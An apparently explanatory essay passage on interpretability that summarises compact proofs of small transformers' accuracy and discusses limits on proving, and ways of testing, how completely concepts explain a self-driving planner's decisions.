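In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how small transformers work to shorten proofs of their accuracy. They trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that each transformer attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to.

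| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves out many small effects inside the network. They do little harm in practice, but a proof must hold even if they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues warn that the worst-case error can grow quickly from one component to the next until the guarantee is worthless, a serious problem for a planner with many layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends such proofs for judging an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

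Pessimists need to prove that every description below a stated length mispredicts the planner's output by at least a stated amount in at least a stated share of realistic scenes. The bounds from Rao and from Suzuki and Wang are the nearest results, but neither guarantees errors large enough to matter on a road.

Chaitin's theorem also makes it unlikely that anyone will prove a planner needs a thousand-page explanation, even if it does. Under the theorem, the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove that any particular behaviour requires a program longer than some fixed length. That length is probably no more than a few pages of code, because a program that searches through all possible proofs can itself be short. The same limit applies to proofs that no short program comes close to the planner's behaviour, because they would also prove that no short program reproduces it exactly.

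Engineers can prove a minimum number of errors for any explanation limited to a given list of concepts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 scenes have the same speed and route, and the planner stops in 30 of them. An explanation that uses only speed and route must give the same forecast for all 100, so it will be wrong at least 30 times, however long it is. Adding the colour of the traffic light might reduce the minimum to 12, and adding pedestrians might reduce it to 5. If adding "red reflection" then reduced it to zero, engineers would have found a concept that was missing from their list.

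If the minimum stayed at 5 after people had added every concept they could think of, that would be better evidence for the pessimists' view than any number of failed searches. It would show that the planner responds to something not on the list, though someone might still think of the missing concept later. The test needs scenes that match on every listed concept but differ in other ways. Fifty yes-or-no concepts have about a million billion combinations, so recorded driving would contain few such matches, and engineers would have to create them in a simulator.
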